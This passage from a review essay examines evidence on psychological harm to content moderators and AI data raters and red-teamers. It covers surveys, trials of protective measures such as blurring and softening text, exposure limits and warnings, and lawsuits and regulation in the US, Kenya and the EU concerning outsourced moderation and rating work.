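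Abdelkadir and colleagues found much more distress in Africa. They surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 countries, most of whom had worked for outsourcing firms on content from Meta or TikTok. On the CORE-10, 55 per cent scored in the two highest bands. The "moderate-to-severe" group in the two earlier surveys also includes the moderate band, so comparing the percentages understates the gap. The average score was 21.9, compared with 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's survey.

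Former Meta moderators were worst off, with 38 of 49 in the top two bands, compared with 16 of 34 former TikTok moderators and 14 of 44 current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' own online groups, which may attract people with grievances. At least one of the 15 interviewees had taken part in a lawsuit against a former employer.

All three surveys rely on a short questionnaire about general distress, which cannot diagnose PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues used a PTSD questionnaire and, for their American sample, diagnostic interviews. That sample consisted of 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 people with similar ages, incomes and hours who labelled inoffensive data or provided technical support. Five of the moderators scored high enough on the questionnaire for probable PTSD. In the interviews, only one moderator and none of the comparison group met the criteria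 for current PTSD.

Questionnaires may therefore overstate the rate of PTSD several times over, though 19 people are too few to say by how much. Four workers in the comparison group (about 15 per cent), who had never done moderation, also scored above the threshold. The same caution applies to the international sample, because nobody interviewed the 25.9 per cent of moderators who scored above the threshold.

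The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison workers', but both averages were low, at 5.6 and 0.04 on a scale that goes up to 80. Part of this gap arose because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying traumatic event, and they counted such an event for all 19 moderators but only one comparison worker. The evidence on depression is more worrying. Three moderators and no comparison workers had a current mood disorder. If three cases fell at random among the 45 people, all of them would be moderators about 7 per cent of the time, so this difference could be due to chance.

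*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators in a resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. Secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, averaged 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly. This is some evidence that moderators don't inevitably get steadily worse, at least in their first year or so.

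However, only 131 people remained in the study at the last measurement. The other 180 had started with somewhat higher stress, averaging about 21.8 compared with 20.2 for those who stayed. Some had joined too late to be measured a third time, but others may have left because they felt ill. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological suitability. It also employs all the researchers and has an interest in the result. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the programme protected people or they would have been fine anyway.

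### The Kenyan diagnoses

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that doctors had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya (quoted in Abdelkadir and colleagues). The figure comes from a lawsuit. According to the report, graphic material had caused the disorder, including murders, suicides, child sexual abuse and terrorism. Former moderators also reported depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that their dispute with Meta was still going on in November 2026.

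A psychiatrist's assessment is better evidence of illness than a ten-question survey, and so many severe cases among people who did the same job are hard to dismiss as coincidence. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), the psychiatrists Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues describe a case outside Kenya. Their patient was a moderator with PTSD, which they present as an example of secondary trauma.

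To turn the Kenyan number into a rate, researchers would need to know how many moderators worked at the site and how the people whom the doctors examined came forward. People who believe a job has made them ill are more likely to sue, and claimants have a financial reason to emphasise their symptoms, even if most are honest. The diagnoses also can't rule out other causes, such as violence the moderators had experienced themselves. Because the moderators watched videos as well as reading posts, their diagnoses are weaker evidence about raters who only read.

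| Study | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 20 red-teamers | Distress before and after 45 minutes | Large immediate rise |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 red-teamers | Surveys and informal feedback | No significant negative emotions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 67 content workers, including 9 red-teamers | Single questions on sleep and nightmares | Fair to good sleep; nightmares rare |
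| Spence and colleagues | 188 moderators | CORE-10 | 34.6% moderate to severe |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company | CORE-10 | 24.4% moderate to severe |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 moderators in Africa | CORE-10, top two bands only | 55% |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19 American moderators | PTSD questionnaire; diagnostic interview | 5 probable cases; 1 confirmed |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 moderators, falling to 131 | Secondary traumatic stress over time | No significant change |
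| Kenyan court case | More than 140 moderators | Psychiatric assessment | Severe PTSD |

### Does more exposure do more harm?

In most of the surveys, people who saw more harmful content were worse off, as we would usually expect if the content causes illness. In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who met distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who met it less than monthly. Abdelkadir and colleagues divided frequency of exposure into seven steps, from "rare" to "multiple times a day", and each step up went with an extra 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues found that worse sleep correlated with the weekly hours spent on such content (0.36) and with the number of hours worked without a break (0.43). These two measures account for about 13 and 18 per cent of the variation in sleep, respectively.

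Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict symptoms of PTSD or depression in either of their samples. Most participants spent around four hours a day or less on it, possibly because employers had set limits, so the study could have missed an effect that appears only with longer hours.

The results may also depend on how researchers ask about exposure. The CORE-10 surveys asked how often people met distressing content, and somebody who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants to count what "the average person might find upsetting", but people still had to judge that for themselves. Hours worked are less open to this problem. A count of the passages each rater opened, sorted by severity, would be better still, and an outsourcing firm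 could get it from its own records.

In the survey by Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. Support may protect moderators, as they suggest, but the analysis shows only that these factors overlap with exposure and distress. The distress could also come first, since a depressed person may withdraw from colleagues and feel worse about taking a break.

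None of these studies measured how distress changes with the amount of harmful *text* a person reads.

### Poverty, insecurity and other causes

None of the moderator studies measured people's mental health before they started the job. Savio and colleagues came closest, but moderators had already worked for about two months on average when they took the first survey. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, 11 of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 comparison workers. Some may have become depressed before they started moderating. People with a history of depression might also be more likely to end up in this work, if they have fewer other job offers.

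In the survey in Africa, the effects of the content are hard to separate from those of the moderators' circumstances. Many moderators had moved to another country for a job advertised only as customer service or translation. Some then found that their work permits had expired, so they feared the police and could not visit their families. Others could not afford rent or an outside therapist. Any of these problems could make somebody ill, even without exposure to violent videos. Former moderators who had found another job scored 4.1 points lower on the CORE-10 than those who were unemployed, a difference about as large as four or five steps of exposure. Here too the cause could run either way, because severe distress makes it harder to find work.

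Abdelkadir and colleagues compare their results with Spence and DeMarco's to show that African moderators are worse off than those elsewhere. The difference in average scores is far too large to be chance, but the samples differed in more than working conditions. About two thirds of the African sample saw distressing content several times a day, whereas 29 per cent of Spence and DeMarco's sample saw it daily. The African sample also included many former moderators, who were more distressed than current ones, while Spence and DeMarco's included only people still employed at one company.

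Poverty can't be the whole explanation, though. The American moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study found their worst work-related memories more distressing than the comparison workers did, even though more than half of the moderators earned at least $90,000 a year. Content is also not always the worst part of a job. Half of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's study who had previously worked in customer support said that moving to moderation had improved their well-being.

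Studies of people who still do the job can also underestimate harm, because they miss those who left when they became ill. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, and several interviewees said they had got worse after leaving. A rater who seems to be coping during a contract may therefore have symptoms later that the employer never sees.

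The biggest uncertainty for raters is whether results from images apply to text. A rater can skim a passage or stop picturing it more easily than a video. But a rater deciding whether a long story describes consent must read it closely and imagine what the characters want, whereas a moderator may need only a few seconds to recognise a beheading. Zhang and colleagues' sample doesn't resolve this, because most of the people who worked with text also worked with images. A developer could find out by testing new raters before their first day, assigning some to violent text and others to ordinary text for the same pay, and testing both groups again months after they stop. The raters would have to agree to this in advance, knowing what they might read.

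## Which protections reduce the harm?

The best evidence is for protections designed for images, such as showing them in greyscale or blurring them until the moderator chooses to look. But raters of language models mostly read text, and in a 2025 trial, softening hateful comments made no measurable difference to readers' mood. Sensible arguments and some survey data support exposure limits, honest warnings and the freedom to stop, but apparently no controlled trials have tested them with raters. Most of the advice for red-teamers is adapted from other professions by analogy.

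### Hiding part of a picture

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images with moderators doing live reviews, and measured their emotions before and after. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, report that these were Google's own moderators. The moderators felt more positive with greyscale and still caught the most violent images, but blurring irritated them.

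Das and colleagues then tested whether blur works better when people can control it. They paid each crowdworker to sort three pornographic, three violent and three harmless images. Each person used one of six interfaces and answered questions about doing such work as a job.

| Interface | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | "I would feel emotionally drained" | "I would feel burned out" |
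|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% | 32% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% | 16% |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 | 36% | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear a patch | −1.6 | 51% | 46% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear a patch | +0.4 | 18% | 21% |

Strong fixed blur made the work seem less draining, but people could no longer sort the images accurately. Hovering, which clears a small patch for as long as the mouse rests on it, had a similar benefit without reducing accuracy. People who had to click to clear each patch expected to feel worse than people with no blur, perhaps because of the clicking.

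For these answers, each person spent about a quarter of an hour on the task and then predicted how they would feel after doing it for a full day. When asked how they had felt during the task, people using different interfaces did not differ significantly. Das and colleagues contrast their results with those from Google, where they say the blur was fixed, but elsewhere in the paper they say that Google's moderators could hover to see the original. The results may differ simply because people who review images all day have less patience with blur than people who review nine.

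*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* tested six techniques for video and reported that turning the footage into a cartoon and mixing in pleasant videos each significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions.

### Why text is harder to soften

Blurring can protect people who moderate images, because they can often tell from a blurred outline that an image is pornographic. It doesn't work for text, because a rater can't judge a passage that is too blurred to read, and takes in all of it if it is still legible. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *HateBuffer* that hateful text does harm through its meaning, whereas an image often does so through what the viewer immediately sees.

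A summary would spare the rater some detail, but whoever writes it may make the rater's decision for them. The rater in Kenya who had to label a story about a rape needed to know how the victim's behaviour changed. If someone had summarised the story for her as "a rape" or "a sexual encounter", they would already have decided the label.

Park and colleagues tried a less drastic approach, softening only the worst words. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional website. One group of 20 saw the comments unaltered, with the target and the offensive words marked. For a second group, a grey box hid the target. A third group saw milder wording written by GPT-4o, so that "downfall" became "embarrassing moment". The last group got both changes and could click to see the original words. Mood is scored from −24 to 24, where higher is better, and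 severity from 1 to 5.

| Group | Mood before | Mood after | Average severity given to hateful comments | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered comments | 12.0 | 2.0 | 3.94 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 | 2.7 | 3.56 | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 10.4 | 0.2 | 3.66 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 | −0.3 | 3.58 | 25.2 |

Mood fell steeply in every group, and afterwards the groups did not differ significantly in mood or fatigue. Yet 75 per cent of the people who read softened wording agreed that it had protected their mental well-being. Some participants said that the changes kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions, an effect that the mood and fatigue questionnaires would not have detected. With 20 people per group and a single one-hour session, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But on average, the two groups with softened wording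 ended in a slightly worse mood than the group with unaltered comments.

Softening also made the task take about 44 per cent longer, so a rater paid per comment would earn about 31 per cent less an hour. Participants decided whether to keep or delete comments about as accurately as before, but judged the hateful ones to be less severe, which would be a problem for a developer training a safety classifier on severity ratings. Two of the researchers also had to choose the best of GPT-4o's rewordings. This is worth doing if 80 people will read the same comment, but achieves little if only three will.

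### Reading less of it

AI can sort text before any rater sees it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) studies hostility towards immigrants in 277,902 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts. A language model discarded the comments unrelated to immigration, which left 25,974. Six crowdworkers then labelled 5,000 of those.

The crowdworkers therefore read less than 2 per cent of the original collection, but what they read was more hostile than the rest. Hakimi and colleagues wanted enough hostile examples to train a classifier, so they aimed for a sample in which GPT-5.2 had labelled 40 per cent of the comments hostile, up from 30 per cent of the comments left after filtering. OpenAI's sampling for its own safety classifier had a similar effect. Such sorting shortens a project, but a rater who works full shifts may see more abuse per hour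 than they would without it. Hakimi and colleagues did not measure how the crowdworkers felt.

A daily limit directly reduces raters' exposure to harmful material. Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, received only 50 memes a day and had a daily 15-minute session on mental well-being. By comparison, Sama's raters reported handling at least 150 passages per shift. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which involved potentially toxic posts, researchers hired four part-time workers for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. The evidence for such limits comes mainly from surveys in which people who spent longer on harmful content, especially without a break, slept worse. Nobody seems to have compared 50 items a day with 100, so the specific limits are sensible guesses.

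Rotation, in which raters take turns on the worst material, spreads the reading over more people. Suppose ten raters each read 100 violent passages a day, and their employer brings in ten more raters so that everyone reads 50. If harm rises in proportion to the amount read, total harm stays the same and twice as many people share it. If people cope well with up to 60 passages and badly beyond that, rotation prevents most of the harm. Existing studies don't show which is closer to the truth. Sharing the burden may be fairer either way, but only if the new raters agree to it.

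Breaks with pleasant pictures probably help moderators only a little. In *Awe Versus Aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts, with pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes shown during breaks. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit. Moderators who had done the job longer had a worse experience of the task. Pleasant videos did help people who were moderating video, so the effect may depend on the material, the length of the task or the participants.

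### What raters learn before they agree

A warning gives raters a chance to refuse if it describes the task honestly. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, 16 of them in industry. Some thought an accurate task description was warning enough. One put "toxicity" and "minority groups" among the task's keywords, and another wrote that there "might be sensitive or controversial material". A few gave explicit warnings, including one who said that the task could cause fear and depression.

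Some designers deliberately kept warnings vague because they worried that a frank one would put people off or prime them to see bias where they otherwise wouldn't. The second worry is reasonable in an experiment on first impressions, but much less so in ordinary labelling, where the guidelines tell raters what to look for anyway. One designer also noticed more answers that were short and vague after failing to warn workers properly, so poor warnings may also reduce the quality of the data.

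*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports on separate one-hour sessions in which 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms discussed possible warnings. They disagreed about what "sensitive" meant, and some designers took it to mean private information about the workers. One platform employee suggested giving the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. That would be more informative, but it could also mislead, because if the figure applies to each passage, a rater who reads 200 passages has an 87 per cent chance of seeing such content at least once.

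It is unclear whether a warning makes the text less distressing to read. Research on social media reviewed by Qian and colleagues suggests that some warnings increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people who have been through trauma. The stronger argument for warnings is that they let raters decline a task, provided other work is available.

### The price of stopping

Some raters find out what they can't bear only when they see it. One crowdworker in the sessions watched a violent fight before realising that they never wanted another task in which somebody got hurt. Another found parts of a task very stressful and wished they could have skipped them, but said "I had no option than to complete it".

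Paying workers only when they finish a task can pressure them to continue when they want to stop. One designer whom Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed told workers that they could leave at any time without harming their record, but they would lose their pay. Suppose a half-hour task pays $6 on completion and the worst passage comes after 20 minutes. By then the worker has done $4 worth of work, but will be paid nothing unless they continue for another ten minutes. The incentive to continue is stronger when the passage comes later in the task. Paying for the part already done would remove most of this pressure, and at least one designer in the co-design sessions was willing to do so because unfinished work was still useful.

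Letting raters skip single passages would also help, since a rater may be able to handle everything in a batch except descriptions of child abuse. Some research projects go further, such as *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments whose student annotators could stop at any point if the material became too much.

Higher pay is a more awkward remedy. Several crowdworkers thought $30 to $50 an hour would be fair for this work, but one of them had earned $12.50. Some designers feared that a bonus would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warnings. One proposed paying more for severe tasks without advertising it. That would avoid the temptation, but it would also hide the extra pay from people deciding whether to accept the work. Paying well for all rating work would be better, because nobody would give up a large bonus by turning down the most severe tasks.

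Developers may also fail to hear from the people a task upset most. One designer pointed out that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so anyone who quit early never saw it. Another adapted a survey tool to ask people why they were leaving.

### Choosing who reads it

Platforms can let workers filter out subjects or can restrict a task to people with suitable experience. One platform employee favoured reserving tasks about self-harm for experts, reasoning that people used to grim material are better prepared. This is plausible, but they may also have seen too much of it already. Filters depend on workers knowing their own limits and being able to afford to turn down work. Some crowdworkers preferred to decide task by task because a filter might leave them with too little work.

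Excluding vulnerable people can also make the labels worse, since members of a group under attack may recognise threats that others miss. One designer wanted to include marginalised people and so chose not to screen workers. Another ignored the platform's filter because the study needed people sensitive to the subject. A developer who wants such people's judgement could give them shorter shifts and more control over what they read, instead of excluding them or treating their distress as part of the method.

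### Counselling and colleagues

Counselling is the most familiar form of support, but the evidence for it among moderators is weak. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available. But those who used the services were not significantly less distressed than those who didn't. People who feel ill are more likely to seek counselling, so this result doesn't show that it fails. A fair test would offer counselling to a randomly chosen group of moderators first and to the rest later.

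Moderators also have reasons to avoid counselling. Some feared that they would traumatise the counsellor, or that the counsellor would report them to their employer. Others wanted to leave work at work. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend counsellors who are clearly separate from the employer, written exercises that don't require people to describe what they saw, and paid peer supporters who have done the job themselves.

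Counselling also does little for raters who have no time to attend. The four Sama raters told Perrigo that sessions were unhelpful, and that they were rare because raters were under pressure to be productive. One said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama said that staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time.

### Stepping out of role

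Red-teamers have a different problem because they have to think like the attacker. Pendse and colleagues looked for professions with a similar problem and adapted those professions' habits. The researchers have not tested any of these ideas on red-teamers, and nobody else appears to have done so.

Actors sometimes remain affected by a part after the performance, and some who played patients with depression or cancer for medical students began to have similar symptoms. Actors guard against this by "de-roling", which means deliberately returning to being themselves after a performance, and by talking with other performers about how the part felt. Red-teamers could do something similar by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person sitting nearby, and by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks and logging out of it at the end. The team could then discuss how it felt to succeed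 as well as which attacks worked. Pendse and colleagues think secrecy agreements may not cover feelings, in which case red-teamers from different companies could discuss those feelings together.

One proposal, borrowed from therapists and social workers, is to vary red-teamers' caseloads so that nobody tests a model on child abuse month after month. Another is for red-teamers to think of their work as part of a larger effort to protect people, which might help someone who feels ashamed of being good at it. But a sense of mission costs an employer nothing, and it could make a struggling red-teamer feel guilty about asking for a break.

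Conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation, where the dose matters. Before starting, they ask colleagues what the material is like and picture themselves coping with it. Some imagine putting on a raincoat or sitting behind bulletproof glass. They also learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of the work or feeling sick, and cut back when these appear. Red-teamers could easily try most of these methods. But the methods rely on people to notice their own decline and on managers to let them stop, so they can't replace a limit that applies to everyone.

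### What companies promise and what workers get

In its published account of its work with outside red-teamers, OpenAI calls for "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent", as Pendse and colleagues note. Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, asks task designers to declare sensitive content and lets them add keywords that describe it. These standards cover much of what crowdworkers ask for, but not the option to stop without losing the pay they have earned.

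Enforcement is the larger gap. In the interviews by Qian, Shaw and colleagues, one industry designer described company guidelines on informing workers but said "there would be no consequences" for ignoring them. Only one industry designer described a department that checked every part of a task before release. University researchers needed approval from an ethics board, but all of them said their boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Few of the crowdworkers in the co-design sessions could remember a platform ever asking what content they were willing to see.

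A promise to raters can also fail to reach them when a developer hires an outsourcing firm, as may have happened with the opt-out that OpenAI believed Sama's raters had. A developer could easily check by asking the firm for records of how many passages each rater opened and skipped, and what those who skipped were paid. If hardly anyone on a project with violent text skips a passage, the raters probably don't believe they can skip without penalty.

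## What do companies legally owe to raters?

A company that employs a rater generally has to pay the minimum wage and keep the work reasonably safe. It owes much less to a rater hired as an independent contractor, and a developer that buys ratings from an outsourcing firm may owe the firm's raters nothing directly. Raters and content moderators have challenged both limits. They have won settlements in the United States and the right to sue Meta in Kenya, but no court appears to have decided whether a developer must compensate someone for harm caused by reading text for a language model.

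### Employees, contractors and clients

Nearly every dispute involves two legal questions: whether the rater is an employee, and whether the developer is responsible for conditions at a firm it hired. Sama, which OpenAI hired, employed its raters as salaried staff, so only OpenAI's responsibility was in doubt. People who rate replies on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, sign up as independent contractors, so they have to argue that they are employees of any company.

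Being an employee doesn't help with every claim. In California, employees who are injured at work normally claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault, and can't sue their employer for negligence, whereas contractors can. A rater's lawyers may therefore want to show that the rater was an employee in a case about wages, but may have less reason to do so in a case about trauma. A rater employed by an outsourcing firm can also try to sue the firm's client, usually by arguing that the client controlled the work.

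Most of the main cases concern moderators who reviewed social media posts, not raters who trained AI.

| Case | Who sued | Main complaint | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scola v. Facebook, California | Moderators | Psychological injury | $52 million settlement |
| McKinney v. Scale AI, California | AI raters | Employment status and pay | $12.5 million settlement, preliminarily approved |
| Schuster v. Scale AI, California | AI raters | Psychological injury | No known decision on the injuries |
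| Motaung v. Sama and Meta, Kenya | Moderators | Working conditions | Meta's attempt to leave the case failed |
| Arendse and others v. Meta, Sama and Majorel, Kenya | Moderators | Dismissal and working conditions | Meta's attempt to leave the case failed; interim orders set aside |

### What Facebook's moderators won

In September 2018, moderators sued Facebook in a California state court. Androvett's *Content Moderators Reach Class Settlement with Facebook for $52 Million* describes their allegation that the company had failed to protect them from the psychological effects of repeatedly seeing child sexual abuse, beheadings and other disturbing images. The moderators worked for outside firms, so they were suing the client rather than their employers.

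Facebook agreed to pay $52 million in a preliminary settlement in 2020, and a judge in San Mateo County gave final approval in July 2021, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021), a press release from the plaintiffs. One of the moderators' lawyers writes in Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands* that the settlement covered more than 14,000 people in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida. The $52 million comes to about $3,700 per person before lawyers' fees. Each person was due $1,000, and the settlement also had to cover mental health treatment.

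Facebook also agreed to change working practices at all its American moderation sites, whichever firm ran them. These changes may matter more than the money, because they show that a client can improve conditions at its contractors when it has a reason to. They did not cover moderators in other countries, such as those at Sama's office in Nairobi.

Facebook denied the allegations and accepted no legal liability, according to Top Class Actions. The settlement therefore created no rule that binds other companies. AI developers could use it to estimate roughly what such a case might cost them, but not to predict whether they would lose in court.

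Two TikTok moderators, Reece Young and Ashley Velez, brought a similar claim in federal court. They had watched hours of disturbing videos for outside firms TikTok had hired, and said TikTok had not taken reasonable measures to reduce the harm. TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case. In its *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the primary question was whether the moderators had adequately alleged that TikTok controlled the work. At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so moderators whose claims survive the motion still have to produce evidence.

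### The two Scale AI disputes

Raters on Outlier have sued Scale AI over their pay and, separately, over their mental health. Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed the main pay case in San Francisco. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that the company promised people $25 to $40 an hour, then automatically reduced or withheld payment when a project ran over its time limit. He also argued that Scale AI had wrongly classified the workers, whose tasks included labelling data and evaluating replies to prompts, as independent contractors.

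California uses a three-part "ABC test" to decide such cases. As the law firm behind King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains, the law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker:

- is free of the company's control;
- does work outside the company's usual business; and
- runs an independent business of their own.

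The company has to prove all three parts; otherwise, the rater is an employee. Suppose a teacher rates replies on Outlier for ten hours a week. She chooses her own hours, which helps the company show that it doesn't control her work, but software-enforced time limits count against it. The other two parts look harder to prove. Scale AI sells labelled data and ratings, so rating is hardly outside its usual business, and a teacher who earns a second income from one platform doesn't run a rating business.

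Scale AI disputed the claims. The parties settled through mediation for $12.5 million, and the court gave preliminary approval. Because the case settled, no judge or jury decided whether the raters were employees under the test, or whether disturbing work had made anyone ill.

What companies legally owe to raters is at issue in Schuster v. Scale AI, a proposed class action filed in federal court on 17 January 2025 by six contractors seeking to represent others in the same position. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, they claim that the "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" material they had to work with seriously damaged their mental health. Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's publication, lists depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury among the alleged injuries. Moral injury fits this work better than it fits most moderation, because some raters say they had to write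 disturbing prompts themselves.

In its defence, Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers beforehand and lets them stop. That is a serious answer if it is true in practice, but a court might still ask how specific the warnings were and whether people who stopped lost pay or future tasks.

Raters would also have to show that the work caused their illness, and research on moderators rarely separates the effects of the content from those of insecure work or earlier depression. A civil court usually needs only to find causation more likely than not, and it can hear evidence about each person that a survey doesn't collect. But thousands of claims are harder to try together if the injuries differ greatly from person to person.

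### The petition to Kenya's parliament

In July 2023, four of the Kenyans who labelled text for ChatGPT's safety classifier petitioned parliament to investigate their treatment and the outsourcing firms that do such work in Kenya. They also wanted a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and recognition of exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

A petition can lead to an inquiry or a new law, but parliament can't award the petitioners damages or make OpenAI defend itself, as a court could. The large Kenyan lawsuits, often mentioned with this petition, are about moderating Facebook.

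### Can moderators sue Meta in Kenya?

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content at Sama's office in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over pay and conditions there. In March 2023, 43 moderators brought a second case after Sama announced it would stop moderating content and cut their jobs. The group, which grew to about 185, called the redundancies a sham and said Majorel, the firm taking over the work, would not consider them for jobs. They also asked the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreements. According to DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024), the moderators say they lost their jobs after trying to form a union.

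The amount at stake is unclear. AP reports that the moderators want $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators had claimed a million shillings each, or about $8,000. The petition seeks damages under several headings, so the smaller sum may cover only one of them.

Meta tried to have both cases against it struck out. It argued that it was a foreign company with no real or virtual presence in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to it, and that Sama had employed the moderators. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that an American company did business in Australia because it had many online customers there.

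On 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal of Kenya dismissed Meta's appeals in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). The judges held that whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it had employed the moderators were questions of fact, which needed evidence and a full hearing. They did not decide either question, but the ruling means that Meta has to defend the cases.

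The same judges gave a second judgment that day, which was much worse for the moderators. In June 2023 Byram Ongaya, a lower court judge, had found that Meta was their "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was merely its agent. Ongaya reasoned that Meta owned the work, supplied the digital workspace, set the rules, supervised performance with digital tools, and calculated and provided the pay, while Sama recruited and trained people and gave them an office. Ongaya extended expiring contracts and ordered the companies to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling".

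In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the Court of Appeal of Kenya set all of this aside. The judges objected that the lower court had reached firm conclusions on disputed facts before hearing the evidence, when it should only have decided whether temporary protection was justified. Whether the work had made people ill was also a matter for trial. According to Sama, the moderators had at the time produced one medical report, about a case of insomnia. Doctors' diagnoses of PTSD in more than 140 moderators became public three months later.

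The 2023 finding is therefore not settled Kenyan law. However, the appeal judges did not reject its reasoning about digital control, and the trial court could reach the same conclusion after hearing both sides. According to Ngugi, the dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, more than two years after the appeal.

### How much control makes a client responsible?

Meta's best argument is that the moderators had written contracts with a Kenyan company that accepted it was their employer. Majorel's lawyer likewise argued that a court need not infer a hidden employment relationship when a known employer has come forward. Meta added that it could not extend contracts it had never signed, and that only the immigration authorities could issue work permits. Sama described itself as a service provider and Meta as its customer.

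This argument has some merit, because almost every business that buys a service sets standards for it. A bank does not become the employer of its cleaners by telling the cleaning firm which floors to wash. Mutemi relied on an earlier Kenyan case. By her account, it held that whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when a worker is harmed. On that view, the amount of supervision matters more than the contract, and a company supervises much more closely than the bank does if it decides what each person reads, for how long and with what accuracy.

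A court applying the same test could reach different conclusions about OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI chose the text that Sama's raters read and decided in the guidelines how to label difficult cases, but it says it set no productivity targets and left pay and mental health care to Sama. If the court believed this, OpenAI would look more like an ordinary customer than Meta did in Ongaya's description.

Under a rule based on control, a developer that inspects an outsourcing firm, limits shifts and insists on counselling may also face more legal risk than one that sends the text and asks no questions, because those measures are forms of control. Lawmakers could avoid this by making large clients responsible for certain protections regardless of how closely they supervise the work. Ongaya's ruling pointed in this direction by separating an employer's duties under Kenya's Employment Act from the duties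 of whoever owns the work or workplace, which fall mainly under the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

Kenyan politicians have instead considered limiting clients' liability to protect outsourcing jobs. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2024, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, proposed making the outsourcing firm, not its client, liable for its staff's employment claims. Foreign clients can take their contracts elsewhere, and Sama's 1,108 redundancies in April 2026 suggest how many jobs can be lost when one client leaves. But such a law would let injured workers claim only against the outsourcing firm, which is less able to pay than its client.

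Court orders meant to protect workers can lead to other people losing their jobs. Majorel said the 2023 orders kept it from doing the moderation work for which it had already hired and trained staff, and that it had to make more than 200 of them redundant that December.

### The European Union's platform work rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) deals with people who find work through digital platforms. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It could therefore benefit a rater in Lisbon who works through an American platform, but not one in Nairobi who works for a European company.

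The main change in the European Union's directive is to the burden of proof. Where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The burden falls on platforms because, according to the directive's recitals, they know how their algorithms assign and price the work, while workers often can't get that information. The presumption doesn't automatically make every rater an employee, and it applies only to the period from 2 December 2026.

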